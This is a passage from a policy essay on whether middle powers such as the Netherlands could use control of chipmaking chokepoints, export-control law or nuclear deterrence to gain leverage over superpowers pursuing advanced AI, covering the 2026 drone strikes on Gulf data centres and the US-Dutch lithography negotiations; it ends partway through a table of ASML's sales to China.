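Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, has already attacked an American company's data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third site in Bahrain and damaged it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

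Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three separate zones, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the effects as localised and limited. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions.

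The damage lasted much longer than the first reports suggested. Sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that customers had lost data for good. In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

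So a state can do lasting damage to a superpower's computing infrastructure without nuclear weapons, and the prospect of retaliation will not always stop it. But the United States and Israel had already been bombing Iran before it launched the drones, so it had much less to lose than a government at peace. The Dutch government, for instance, could not assume that it would get away with a similar attack, or even survive one politically.

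Iran hit buildings in two Gulf states, and an attack on data centres in the United States would probably have carried a greater risk of escalation. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. The Guard Corps did not demand that anyone slow down AI development, and the reports do not indicate that the strikes delayed a frontier model. The strikes are good evidence that a non-nuclear state can cause harm, but they do little to show that it can use such harm as leverage.

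The strikes may matter most for middle powers that host data centres. The Emirates gained access to advanced AI, but the country's data centres also became a target for one of America's enemies.

### Allies under the American umbrella

The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons of their own, but the United States has promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This is called extended deterrence. Taiwan has no defense treaty with the United States, although it relies heavily on American support.

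How much this promise helps depends on which superpower the ally opposes. If Japan restricted exports to China with American approval, the American arsenal would discourage China from responding with force, in effect giving Japan a second-strike capability. The promise would not protect Japan if it restricted exports to the United States, because it would be defying the state that made the promise.

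The United States could punish an ally without attacking it, by withdrawing troops, delaying weapons deliveries or letting the ally's enemies doubt that American forces would defend it. For governments threatened by Russia, China or North Korea, that could be a more plausible danger than an American strike on their factories. Having their own nuclear weapons would make them less dependent on American protection, so the exclusion argument is partly right even for ordinary export controls.

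American guarantees have also become less reliable. Hoell (2026), writing for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that Washington's turn towards "burden shifting" has led to a "crisis of extended deterrence". An ally that no longer trusts the guarantee has less to lose by defying Washington, but it may also be more frightened and more anxious to keep whatever protection remains.

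### Whether nuclear weapons would be enough

Even a state with nuclear weapons would struggle to use them to stop an AI programme. AI Scenarios argues that any nuclear red line over AI would be "both hazy and terminal".

A nuclear threat to prevent ASI would be hazy because AI improves gradually. A tank crossing a border is easy to recognise, but there is no agreed point at which a model becomes intolerably dangerous, and a developer could approach that point in many small steps. The threat would also be terminal because a nuclear state has no mild way to carry it out. If France made such a threat and an American company then trained a somewhat larger model, France would have to start a war that could destroy it or back down, and the United States would probably expect it to back down.

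*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* is more optimistic. It recommends that European states form a coalition open to others and announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds in advance, in the hope that resistant governments will see that refusing to cooperate would make nuclear relations less stable and leave them worse off. Some ambiguity can be useful, since a developer that does not know exactly where a threshold is may stay further away from it. But ambiguity does not give the coalition anything to do between a warning and a catastrophe. Export controls suit that gap better, because a government can tighten them in stages and relax them if the other side complies.

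Not every nuclear-armed middle power can threaten both superpowers. Russia and France can reach the United States and China with missiles they build themselves. India can reach China but has not tested a missile that could reach the American mainland. North Korea has tested missiles with enough range to reach it, but its arsenal is small and might not survive a first strike.

Britain's nuclear weapons can reach either superpower, but they depend on American support. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads, but its Trident missiles are American and come from a stock the two countries share. British governments say that the prime minister can order a launch without American permission. If the United States ended its support, the missiles would not stop working immediately, but Britain could not easily maintain or replace them over the years. This dependence makes the British deterrent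 more useful in a confrontation with China than in a long dispute with the United States.

At Forethought, Davidson proposes a bargain over AI access in which middle powers would keep a second-strike capability. He does not want them to use it, but he thinks it would give them more leverage when they ask the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to attack them. Of the places he has in mind, only Britain and France have such a capability. He also proposes that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. The United States would have to agree to this in advance, and would have little reason to unless it badly needed its allies' chips.

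Advanced AI might also weaken nuclear deterrents. Some analysts think it could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or make missile defence so effective that any arsenal surviving a first strike would be useless. A superpower could then attack without fearing serious retaliation. Even *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of MAIM, calls undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar", though it considers several ways a superintelligence might do so.

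There are good reasons for doubt. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons rely on old and fairly simple technology, that their operators keep them off computer networks, and that seawater limits how much any sensor can detect, however good its software. Governments would also respond to new dangers, for instance by allowing more people to order a launch. Goldstein and Salib think that some of these responses would protect the arsenal but raise the risk of accidental war. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even ASI would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of advanced AI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

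Time may be the bigger problem. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that governments usually need many years to modify strategic weapons, while an opponent with powerful AI might discover new weaknesses much faster. It adds that the United States has developed but never deployed other options that do not share the weaknesses of its present deterrent. Britain and France have fewer options and rely mainly on a handful of submarines, so an advance in submarine detection would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States or Russia.

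Nobody knows whether such an advance will come. But a nuclear arsenal offers the least certain protection in a confrontation with a superpower that is close to ASI, which is when a state needs one, according to the exclusion argument. Fear of losing an arsenal may be dangerous even if mistaken, because a government that expects a disarming attack has a reason to fire first.

### Who has the weapons and who makes the chips

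Most nuclear-armed states are not among those with the strongest positions in chip production. The table compares all nine nuclear-armed states with the five middle powers that provide the most important parts of the supply chain.

| State | Nuclear protection | Main contribution to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Own arsenal | Chip design, design software, manufacturing tools, some memory |
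| China | Own arsenal | Its own designers and foundries, still behind in several advanced steps |
| Russia | Own arsenal | Very little; raw materials |
| Britain | Own arsenal, with American missiles | Arm's processor designs |
| France | Own arsenal | Specialised wafers, research |
| India | Own arsenal | Many design engineers, assembly |
| Israel | Own arsenal, which it does not acknowledge | Design teams, networking chips, measuring tools |
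| Pakistan | Own arsenal | None of importance |
| North Korea | Own arsenal | None of importance |
| Netherlands | American umbrella | EUV lithography machines |
| Germany | American umbrella | Optics and lasers for EUV machines |
| Taiwan | No formal guarantee | Fabrication and advanced packaging |
| South Korea | American umbrella | High-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | American umbrella | Photoresists, wafers, manufacturing tools |

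Among the middle powers, Britain comes closest to having both nuclear weapons and a hold on the chip supply chain. Arm, based in Cambridge, licenses designs for central processors and their instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out. AI servers need central processors to manage their accelerators, and Nvidia, Amazon and Google all design Arm-based central processors. A reader commenting on Davidson's plan at Forethought noted that Arm and Google DeepMind are still British-registered companies and suggested, as an extreme option, that Britain could take them over.

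Control of Arm would give Britain less leverage than it might seem, because Arm is important but not a chokepoint in the way that ASML is. Arm's customers already have the designs for their current chips, and Intel and AMD sell server processors that use a different instruction set. SoftBank of Japan owns most of Arm's shares, and many of Arm's engineers work abroad. The British government could make future designs slower and more expensive, but it could not stop a superpower from building data centres in the near term.

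France has Soitec, a leading maker of specialised wafers, some of which go into the optical equipment that moves data around data centres. It also has strong public research laboratories and jointly owns with Italy a large stake in STMicroelectronics, which mainly makes chips for cars, industry and consumer devices. These are useful, but TSMC does not rely on France to make AI processors the way it relies on the Netherlands for lithography.

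Israel contributes more to AI hardware than its size would suggest. Nvidia bought the Israeli company Mellanox in 2020, and Nvidia's engineers in Israel design networking equipment that lets thousands of accelerators work together. Israeli companies also make tools for measuring and inspecting chips, and Intel has a large factory in the country. But American companies own the most valuable of these operations, and Israel relies on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support, so it would find it very hard to use its engineers' work to put pressure on Washington.

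India has a large share of the world's chip design engineers, many of whom work for foreign companies. Its government is subsidising assembly plants and factories for older generations of chips. In AI, India is still mainly a customer. Gupta reports that 90 per cent of India's AI compute runs on American servers with chips made in Taiwan, and that all of the more than 38,000 processors in the government's AI programme are foreign.

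Russia has the largest nuclear arsenal of any middle power and could threaten a superpower with destruction, but it has almost nothing to withhold from an AI developer. Its chip industry is one of the weakest, with factories many generations behind TSMC's. It does produce palladium and gases that chipmakers use, and before 2022 Ukrainian plants purified neon from Russian steelworks for lithography lasers. When Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted those supplies, chipmakers drew on their stocks and found other sources.

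A list of only nuclear-armed middle powers would include Russia, Pakistan and North Korea but leave out the states that make EUV machines, AI processors and most high-bandwidth memory. That would be a poor way to choose the states that could affect the supply of chips, though it might be reasonable in a study of who could survive a war with a superpower.

### The pressure to arm

Non-nuclear states could respond by seeking nuclear weapons. An arsenal would probably cost less than a frontier AI industry, and it would not require a state to share decisions with a coalition. It would appeal most to a government that mainly fears domination by another country. Nuclear weapons might discourage that country from invading, but they would be much less useful against an AI system that had escaped everyone's control. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*,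 Amadori and his co-authors propose collective deterrence instead.

Some reasons for American allies to acquire nuclear weapons have little to do with AI. Hoell sees a deterrence case for letting one or a few of them do so, based on the Cold War idea of "second centers of decision", the idea that an enemy might be able to deter one nuclear-armed ally but not two. But Hoell considers it highly debatable whether this could happen without setting off a wave of proliferation, and expects far-reaching damage to international non-proliferation efforts.

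The main legal barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It recognises only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the treaty commits its members to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan are all members. Taiwan, which has limited recognition as a state, says it still considers itself bound by the treaty.

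A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to nuclear weapons, the treaty's subject, have endangered its supreme interests. A government that simply feared another country's AI would therefore have an awkward legal case, although it could argue that AI was about to make its ally's nuclear protection worthless. Other governments would not have to accept that explanation or keep trading with it.

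The legal notice period is also much shorter than the time a state would need to build an arsenal that could survive an attack. Until then, the state would be a target without the protection it wanted. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, a case that Park uses to show how a nuclear-armed state can act against a regional rival. During the Cold War, the United States used its allies' dependence on its protection to push South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret nuclear weapons programmes. A chip-producing state would be especially vulnerable to sanctions over a weapons programme, because its factories need foreign machines, software and materials, and it could lose those supplies years before it had a usable deterrent.

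## When control of a supply gives a government leverage

A government without nuclear weapons can refuse an export licence, but the refusal may not make a superpower change course. Control of a supply gives a government leverage only if the harm from a cut-off would make another state change its policy. Discussions of the chip industry often fail to distinguish leverage from a firm's market share, a government's legal power over the firm, and the harm a cut-off would do, although a government can have all three without having leverage.

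### From market share to a changed decision

A high market share means that buyers rely on a firm today, but it doesn't reliably show how well they would manage without that firm. A firm with most of a market is easy to replace if its rivals have idle factories, while a firm with a small share may be indispensable if it makes the only chemical that a fab has tested. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* instead identifies a chokepoint by its few substitutes, its high barriers to entry, and the difficulty of inventing a way around it. Dylan used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the essay draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export-control talks.

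A government's legal power over a firm depends partly on whether it hosts the firm's headquarters or its factory, the two links that Liu and Turobov record. The government that hosts the factory can stop goods from leaving, whoever owns the company. The government that hosts the headquarters can give orders to the parent company, which may withhold designs, money or engineers from a foreign plant. But the government where the plant is located can tell the local managers to keep producing. For example, Cymer, which belongs to ASML, builds the light sources for EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from shipping them to its parent company.

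Some governments may not recognize the leverage they have. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that about a third of all references to elements of the AI supply chain were to just four of the 137 elements, including public subsidies and data governance. A third of the elements did not appear in any of the documents.

A firm with a near-monopoly can raise its price, whereas a government with legal authority over the firm can refuse it a licence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws this contrast in discussing the refining of raw materials. The government's interests may conflict with the firm's, since the firm loses sales with each refusal.

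The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips shows how a cut-off can do harm without changing a policy. Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30 per cent of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Within days of the announcement, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which limits what those countries can offer Chinese customers.

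The Chinese government has made no obvious concession in response, and analysts expect it to push harder for home-grown chips. But the United States wanted Chinese developers to have less compute, which does not require Beijing's agreement. A middle power that only wanted to slow AI development could also settle for withholding supplies. It would need leverage to obtain a treaty, inspections or guaranteed access to frontier models, because a superpower would have to agree to them.

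### Hubs and structural power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of how trade links become weapons. It describes the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks, firms or computers, and the ties between them. Many of these networks develop a few hubs with far more ties than the other nodes. This happens because newcomers prefer to connect to the hubs others already use, and because the firms at the centre learn more as more business passes through them. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over one can use it against other states.

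A government that controls a hub in a network can gain leverage in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could watch everyone. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

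A state can use a hub on its territory as leverage only if it has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies can obtain information and exclude other countries, as long as they agree with each other. On the internet, the United States can make companies hand over information, but it lacks the domestic institutions to require them to cut off other states. American power therefore varies by network, even though the size of the American economy and army is the same in each case.

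The theory fits the chip industry fairly well. A foundry knows who has ordered which chips and in what quantities, and ASML's engineers work inside their customers' fabs. A government that could require this information might notice a superpower's build-up of compute early, which could be as useful as stopping it. Farrell and Newman warn that their argument does not apply to ordinary commodities with many suppliers, so it would apply much better to EUV machines than to common industrial gases.

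It fits less well in another respect, because chipmaking has several hubs in different countries that depend on one another, whereas banks worldwide send messages through one central service. The Netherlands, for example, has authority over the lithography hub but depends on American design software, American components and the American-led financial system.

Farrell and Newman build on the work of Susan Strange, a British political economist who defined structural power as "the power to decide how things shall be done". She meant the ability to shape the terms on which others trade, produce and defend themselves, rather than to win a particular dispute. She looked for it in four areas: security, production, finance and knowledge. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* argues that compute has become a fifth, or even the foundation of the other four.

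Dylan uses Strange's work to explain why ASML gives the Dutch government so little influence over Washington. Because American firms lead in chip design and design software, nearly every important machine contains something American. If a dispute over lithography escalated, the United States could move it to components, banking or defence, where the Netherlands is weaker.

### Three conditions for leverage

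Dylan concludes that a middle power has to meet three conditions:

1. It controls an asset that the leading powers cannot easily substitute.
2. Losing the asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand the leading power's escalation, at least for a relevant period of time.

The first condition is mostly about engineering and time. The second is harder to judge because it depends on how one measures the losses. A halt in EUV sales could disrupt far more business in the United States than in the Netherlands, but the United States has a much bigger economy to absorb the loss. For the Dutch, ASML is also a large taxpayer and the main customer of many smaller firms.

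Escalation under the third condition can be vertical, where the superpower retaliates within the same industry, or horizontal, where it retaliates through finance, trade or security. China could do both. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes China's control over critical raw materials, magnets and batteries that factories in the United States and allied countries need. Rhodium Group adds that China depends on access to global markets, so large-scale retaliation would also hurt Chinese exporters.

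Leverage also depends on the size of the demand. A superpower that faces a cut-off will compare the damage with what it would lose by giving in. A moderate loss of chips might persuade the United States to let inspectors into a few data centres, but even a severe loss might not persuade it to give up artificial superintelligence while China's intentions remained unclear. The superpower also has to believe that supplies will resume if it agrees and that the supplier won't return next year with another demand.

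The second condition may be too strict for the same reason. A government that feared for its country's survival might accept a larger loss than it could inflict, and a superpower with little at stake might give way. Dylan's evidence also comes from one case, in which the Netherlands was under American pressure and never seriously threatened to cut off the United States. That case is good evidence that owning a chokepoint does not automatically bring influence, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a government made an explicit threat and was prepared to suffer for it.

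### How American law reaches foreign machines

Washington can respond to a supplier's restrictions with its own partly because US export rules cover many goods made abroad. The two main grounds for covering a foreign product are the American share of its value, under the de minimis rule, and how it was made, under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR).

For the de minimis rule, an exporter goes through these steps:

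1. Add up the value of the "controlled" American content. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, this generally means American items that would themselves need a licence or a licence exception to go to the same destination.
2. Divide that sum by the value of the whole product.
3. Compare the result with the threshold, which is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries.

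If a European firm sold a $60 million machine that contained $9 million of controlled American parts, the American share would be 15 per cent. Under the general thresholds, the firm could ship the machine to China without an American licence, but not to Iran.

For some products there is no threshold, and any controlled American content is enough to bring them under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies this rule to certain lithography machines bound for plants that make advanced chips, unless the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. Allied governments could restrict these exports themselves or let Washington apply the restriction to their firms.

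The FDPR doesn't depend on a percentage. Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, counted 11 versions of it in October 2026, for different products and customers. In outline, the exporter asks:

1. Does the product come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does?
2. If it is one of certain chipmaking tools, does it contain a part, even a single chip, from such a plant?
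3. Is it going to a country, customer or use that the rule covers?
4. If so, do the regulations require a licence for this particular sale, and does any exception apply?

Much of the rule's reach comes from the second question. Modern machine tools contain many chips, and most chip factories use some American equipment, so the rule may cover a Dutch or South Korean tool even if its maker bought no major component from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced these rules for chipmaking equipment. Washington has applied them selectively to allies, and Timewell notes that they exempt shipments from Japan.

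If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to American fabs, the United States could use its ordinary export controls to keep Cymer's light sources in California. ASML could then not complete new EUV machines for anyone. The United States could also widen the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to block ASML's sales of older machines to other customers. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper that argues for tighter controls on China, already recommends a wider FDPR as a last resort if allied governments won't restrict their own sales, though it acknowledges that those governments might see this as overreach.

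Such a reply would also hurt the United States. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need ASML's machines, and American AI companies need the chips. Dylan calls such an exchange "mutually assured destruction at best" from the Dutch point of view, because Washington could still apply other forms of pressure after both sides had suffered. Even so, former American officials told Dylan they worried about using the FDPR too freely, since foreign firms might redesign their products without American parts. American leverage also weakens if the country's suppliers and customers start preparing for the next dispute.

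### How long a cut-off takes to hurt

Withholding new chips matters even though the installed ones keep working, because the stock is growing so fast that most of next year's compute has not been built yet.

Suppose, for example, that a superpower has 1 unit of installed compute and that its stock triples every year, so it expects to receive 2 more units in the next twelve months. If all deliveries stop for that year, it will still have 1 unit at the end, instead of 3. If growth then resumes at the old rate, it will reach every later level one year late.

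If the supplier halves deliveries instead, the superpower ends the year with 2 units. At its normal rate, growing from 2 to 3 would take ln 1.5 / ln 3 of a year, or about 4.4 months, and that is how far it falls behind. The general formula is

delay in years = ln (planned stock ÷ actual stock) ÷ ln (yearly growth factor).

Halving deliveries delays the buyer by much less than half a year because the remaining half is still as large as the buyer's entire stock at the start. A partial embargo, or a full one with a lot of smuggling, is therefore weaker than it sounds.

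Using a measured growth rate barely changes the result. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, halting deliveries for a year would still delay growth in capacity by one year, and halving them for a year would delay it by about 4.3 months.

The next table applies the formula to other measures, again with invented figures and a stock that would otherwise triple each year. In the last two rows, a fab receives no new machines, and its chip output stops growing after the first year.

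| Illustrative measure | Planned stock | Actual stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips arrive for one year | 3 | 1 | 12 months |
| Half the expected chips arrive for one year | 3 | 2 | 4.4 months |
| The buyer loses 30 per cent of its compute at once | 1 | 0.7 | 3.9 months |
| No new machines: position after two years | 9 | 5 | 6.4 months |
| No new machines: position after three years | 27 | 7 | 14.7 months |

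Withholding lithography machines does not affect installed compute in the first year, because the fab keeps using the machines it has. The delay then grows and eventually exceeds the delay from the one-year chip embargo. The table probably exaggerates this effect, since a fab can get more compute from the same machines by making better-designed chips or by turning away customers who want phone chips. The first effects may also take longer than a year to appear, because a new machine takes time to install and adjust, and its chips then need packaging and a data centre.

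China's experience fits this slow pattern. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, yet the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. It made them with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the most detailed layers several times.

Withdrawing service would take effect faster than withholding new machines because it affects those already running. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the DUV machines in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site. If its engineers stopped coming, output could start to fall within months. Chinese engineers might manage some of the repairs, and they have reportedly built their own tools to get more out of ASML's machines. EUV machines would be harder to maintain without ASML. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around a nozzle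 in the light source, which engineers have to learn from experience. China has no EUV machines in commercial use, so withdrawing service for them would put more pressure on the United States than on China, because US chips come from EUV machines in Taiwan and Arizona.

Remote access can disappear even faster, as Chinese companies found in November. The table's figure of 3.9 months is based on a country's compute tripling every year. If it only doubled each year, losing 30 per cent of it would set the country back about six months.

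These are delays in compute, and better algorithms and the pooling of chips could make the delays in AI itself shorter, as in the model of attacks on compute. If a foundry kept producing during an embargo and delivered everything afterwards, the buyer would catch up almost at once. To cause a lasting delay, the foundry would have to sell the chips elsewhere or make fewer of them, and either would affect its relations with other customers.

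### How fast a superpower could replace its suppliers

The value of any delay depends on what the superpower does in the meantime. AI Scenarios expects superpowers to have their own supply chains in "a handful of years", but Liu calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion. These claims may partly be about different things, since a country could learn to make good AI chips at home long before it could make every machine and chemical involved.

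"A handful of years" looks about right for factories. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That was close to a best case, because TSMC already had a working process, experienced engineers and access to every supplier. When Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the chips still needed advanced packaging in Taiwan.

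TSMC's Arizona plants give the United States territorial control of some advanced chipmaking, but the company's headquarters and most of its research remain in Taiwan. In a dispute, Washington could keep the finished chips and probably keep the plants running for a time, while Taiwan could withhold engineers and new processes. Intel is a more fully American alternative, and it started making its own most advanced chips in Arizona in 2025. Both companies need machines from the Dutch firm ASML, so building more fabs in the United States reduces the country's dependence on Taiwan but increases the number of Dutch machines it has to buy and maintain.

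Replacing ASML would take longer. Dylan reports estimates that EUV cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, and work on it had begun by the 1990s, more than twenty years before chipmakers used it in volume. An American project would have advantages including Cymer, the original government-funded patents and the knowledge that the method works, but it would still need to match the German mirrors and ASML's skill in assembling the machines. No close precedent shows how quickly a determined superpower could do that, but a few years seems optimistic.

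China has had the strongest reasons to build its own chip supply, and its results are mixed. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion DUV machine designed for 28-nanometre chips and using it to make 7-nanometre ones. Its 5-nanometre process, which relies on DUV, costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and as few as 20 per cent of the chips may work. Huawei aims to have 1.6 million processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in 2026, but most of the accelerators it shipped in 2025 used dies that TSMC made before sanctions stopped the supply.

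These figures come from the American Enterprise Institute, whose case for tighter controls is stronger if China is catching up quickly. Yet the institute also estimates that China's production is only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led industry, seven years after the EUV ban. It calculates that the roughly 90 suitable DUV machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 could process several million wafers a year. Each wafer holds dozens of large processor dies, so Huawei's target would use only a small part of that capacity. Low yields explain some of the gap, and shortages of memory and packaging probably explain more.

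Chinese EUV machines are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not made working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, China would have to manufacture the machines in quantity. China also depends on other countries for purified silicon. It is the largest producer of raw silicon, but Germany and South Korea purified about 69 per cent of the silicon it used, according to Liu.

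A superpower can escape pressure if its domestic industry supplies enough compute for its leading developer, even if that industry is incomplete and inefficient. It can also pay far more than a commercial buyer would. Whether it succeeds in time depends on how close it is to artificial superintelligence when the supplies stop. If it is two years away, a five-year rebuilding programme will not help it much, although its installed chips might be enough to get there. A superpower that is fifteen years away can probably replace most suppliers and continue development.

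The superpower can also start rebuilding before a cut-off, as soon as it takes the possibility seriously. South Korea began developing domestic sources after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals in 2019, and Chinese firms bought large numbers of DUV machines before the allied controls tightened. A long warning gives the target time to stockpile and find alternatives, but with no warning the target has no chance to concede before the damage begins.

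## The Netherlands and Germany: lithography machines

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint under a middle power's control, because no other company makes EUV machines. If a place in the supply chain can give a smaller state leverage over a superpower, the Netherlands should have that leverage. The Dutch government has argued with Washington on and off since 2019 about which customers ASML may serve, and these disputes provide some evidence of how much influence the company brings.

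### How ASML became the only supplier

Lithography machines that use light of a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. ASML's best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres. These DUV machines are called immersion machines because they print through a thin film of water. Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines, but far fewer than ASML, and it has never brought an EUV machine to market.

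EUV light is hard to make and handle. According to Dylan, a laser fires at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, hitting each droplet twice and heating it to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Trumpf, a German engineering company, makes the laser. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source, which has more than 450,000 parts. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, another German company, is the only supplier of these mirrors, which are coated in layers only nanometres thick.

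ASML's monopoly began with American research. In 1996 Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV, and Intel set up a consortium to keep the work going. ASML and Zeiss started a European project in 1998, and the two groups merged a year later. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more potential suppliers of the future machines. ASML received a licence to use the American research, but trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon from getting one. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which had its own EUV licence. This left ASML as the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

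The Dutch economics ministry helped found ASML in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and the equipment maker ASM International, and state subsidies covered about half of the company's research budget in the early years.

ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The company's largest research centre outside Europe is in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose develops the tools that find defects in chips printed with EUV. The Dutch government can stop a finished machine from leaving the country, but ASML can't build one without American and German parts.

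No other way of printing fine circuits is close to replacing EUV. Canon has invested for years in nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer, but the stamps wear out too quickly. ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, so a government that held back a dozen would withhold about a sixth of the world's annual supply.

### The US-Dutch negotiations, 2019 to 2024

The first big dispute was over EUV machines. In 2019, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy freely, and the dispute shifted to those machines.

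In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and urged its allies to do the same. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said the next month that Washington could not simply impose changes on the Netherlands "because the Americans need us too". President Biden raised the matter with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached an unpublished deal with the Dutch to limit sales of immersion machines to China. Japan introduced parallel controls the same year.

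The Dutch rules followed in June 2023. They required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models. Overlay is how precisely a machine lines up each new layer of the circuit with the one below, and it is especially important to Chinese fabs because of their repeated exposures. *When the chips are down* (Marijan, Pullen and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules did not name any country, although they were widely understood to be aimed at China. In July China announced licensing requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and many observers saw this as retaliation for Western controls. China controls about 98 per cent of the world's gallium production.

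In September 2023 the Dutch government gave ASML new licences that let it keep shipping immersion machines to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines there in October and 16 in November. American officials were angry when they found out, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, raised the shipments with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. Rutte also reportedly reprimanded Wennink. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked the licences for the two newest models.

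In October 2023, the United States extended its rules to less precise immersion machines, with an overlay error of up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to plants that make advanced chips. It claimed authority over these Dutch machines by setting the threshold for American content at zero, so that any American content was enough. In September 2024, the Dutch government adopted the 2.4-nanometre limit itself, so ASML applied to The Hague for these licences instead of Washington. In its last rules of the period, issued in December 2024, the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control, among other things, re-exports of ASML machines from third countries.

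The Dutch did much the same with measuring and inspection equipment. From April 2025 they required licences for certain tools already covered by American rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* (2025). Copying American rules lets the Dutch government process the licence applications and present the policy as its own. But it gains little freedom to change that policy, because the American rule for the older immersion machines would apply again if the Netherlands dropped its control.

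Chinese customers bought heavily while they could. In the table below, the 2022 and 2023 figures come from Dylan, the 2025 figure from Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), and the other two from Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026).

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
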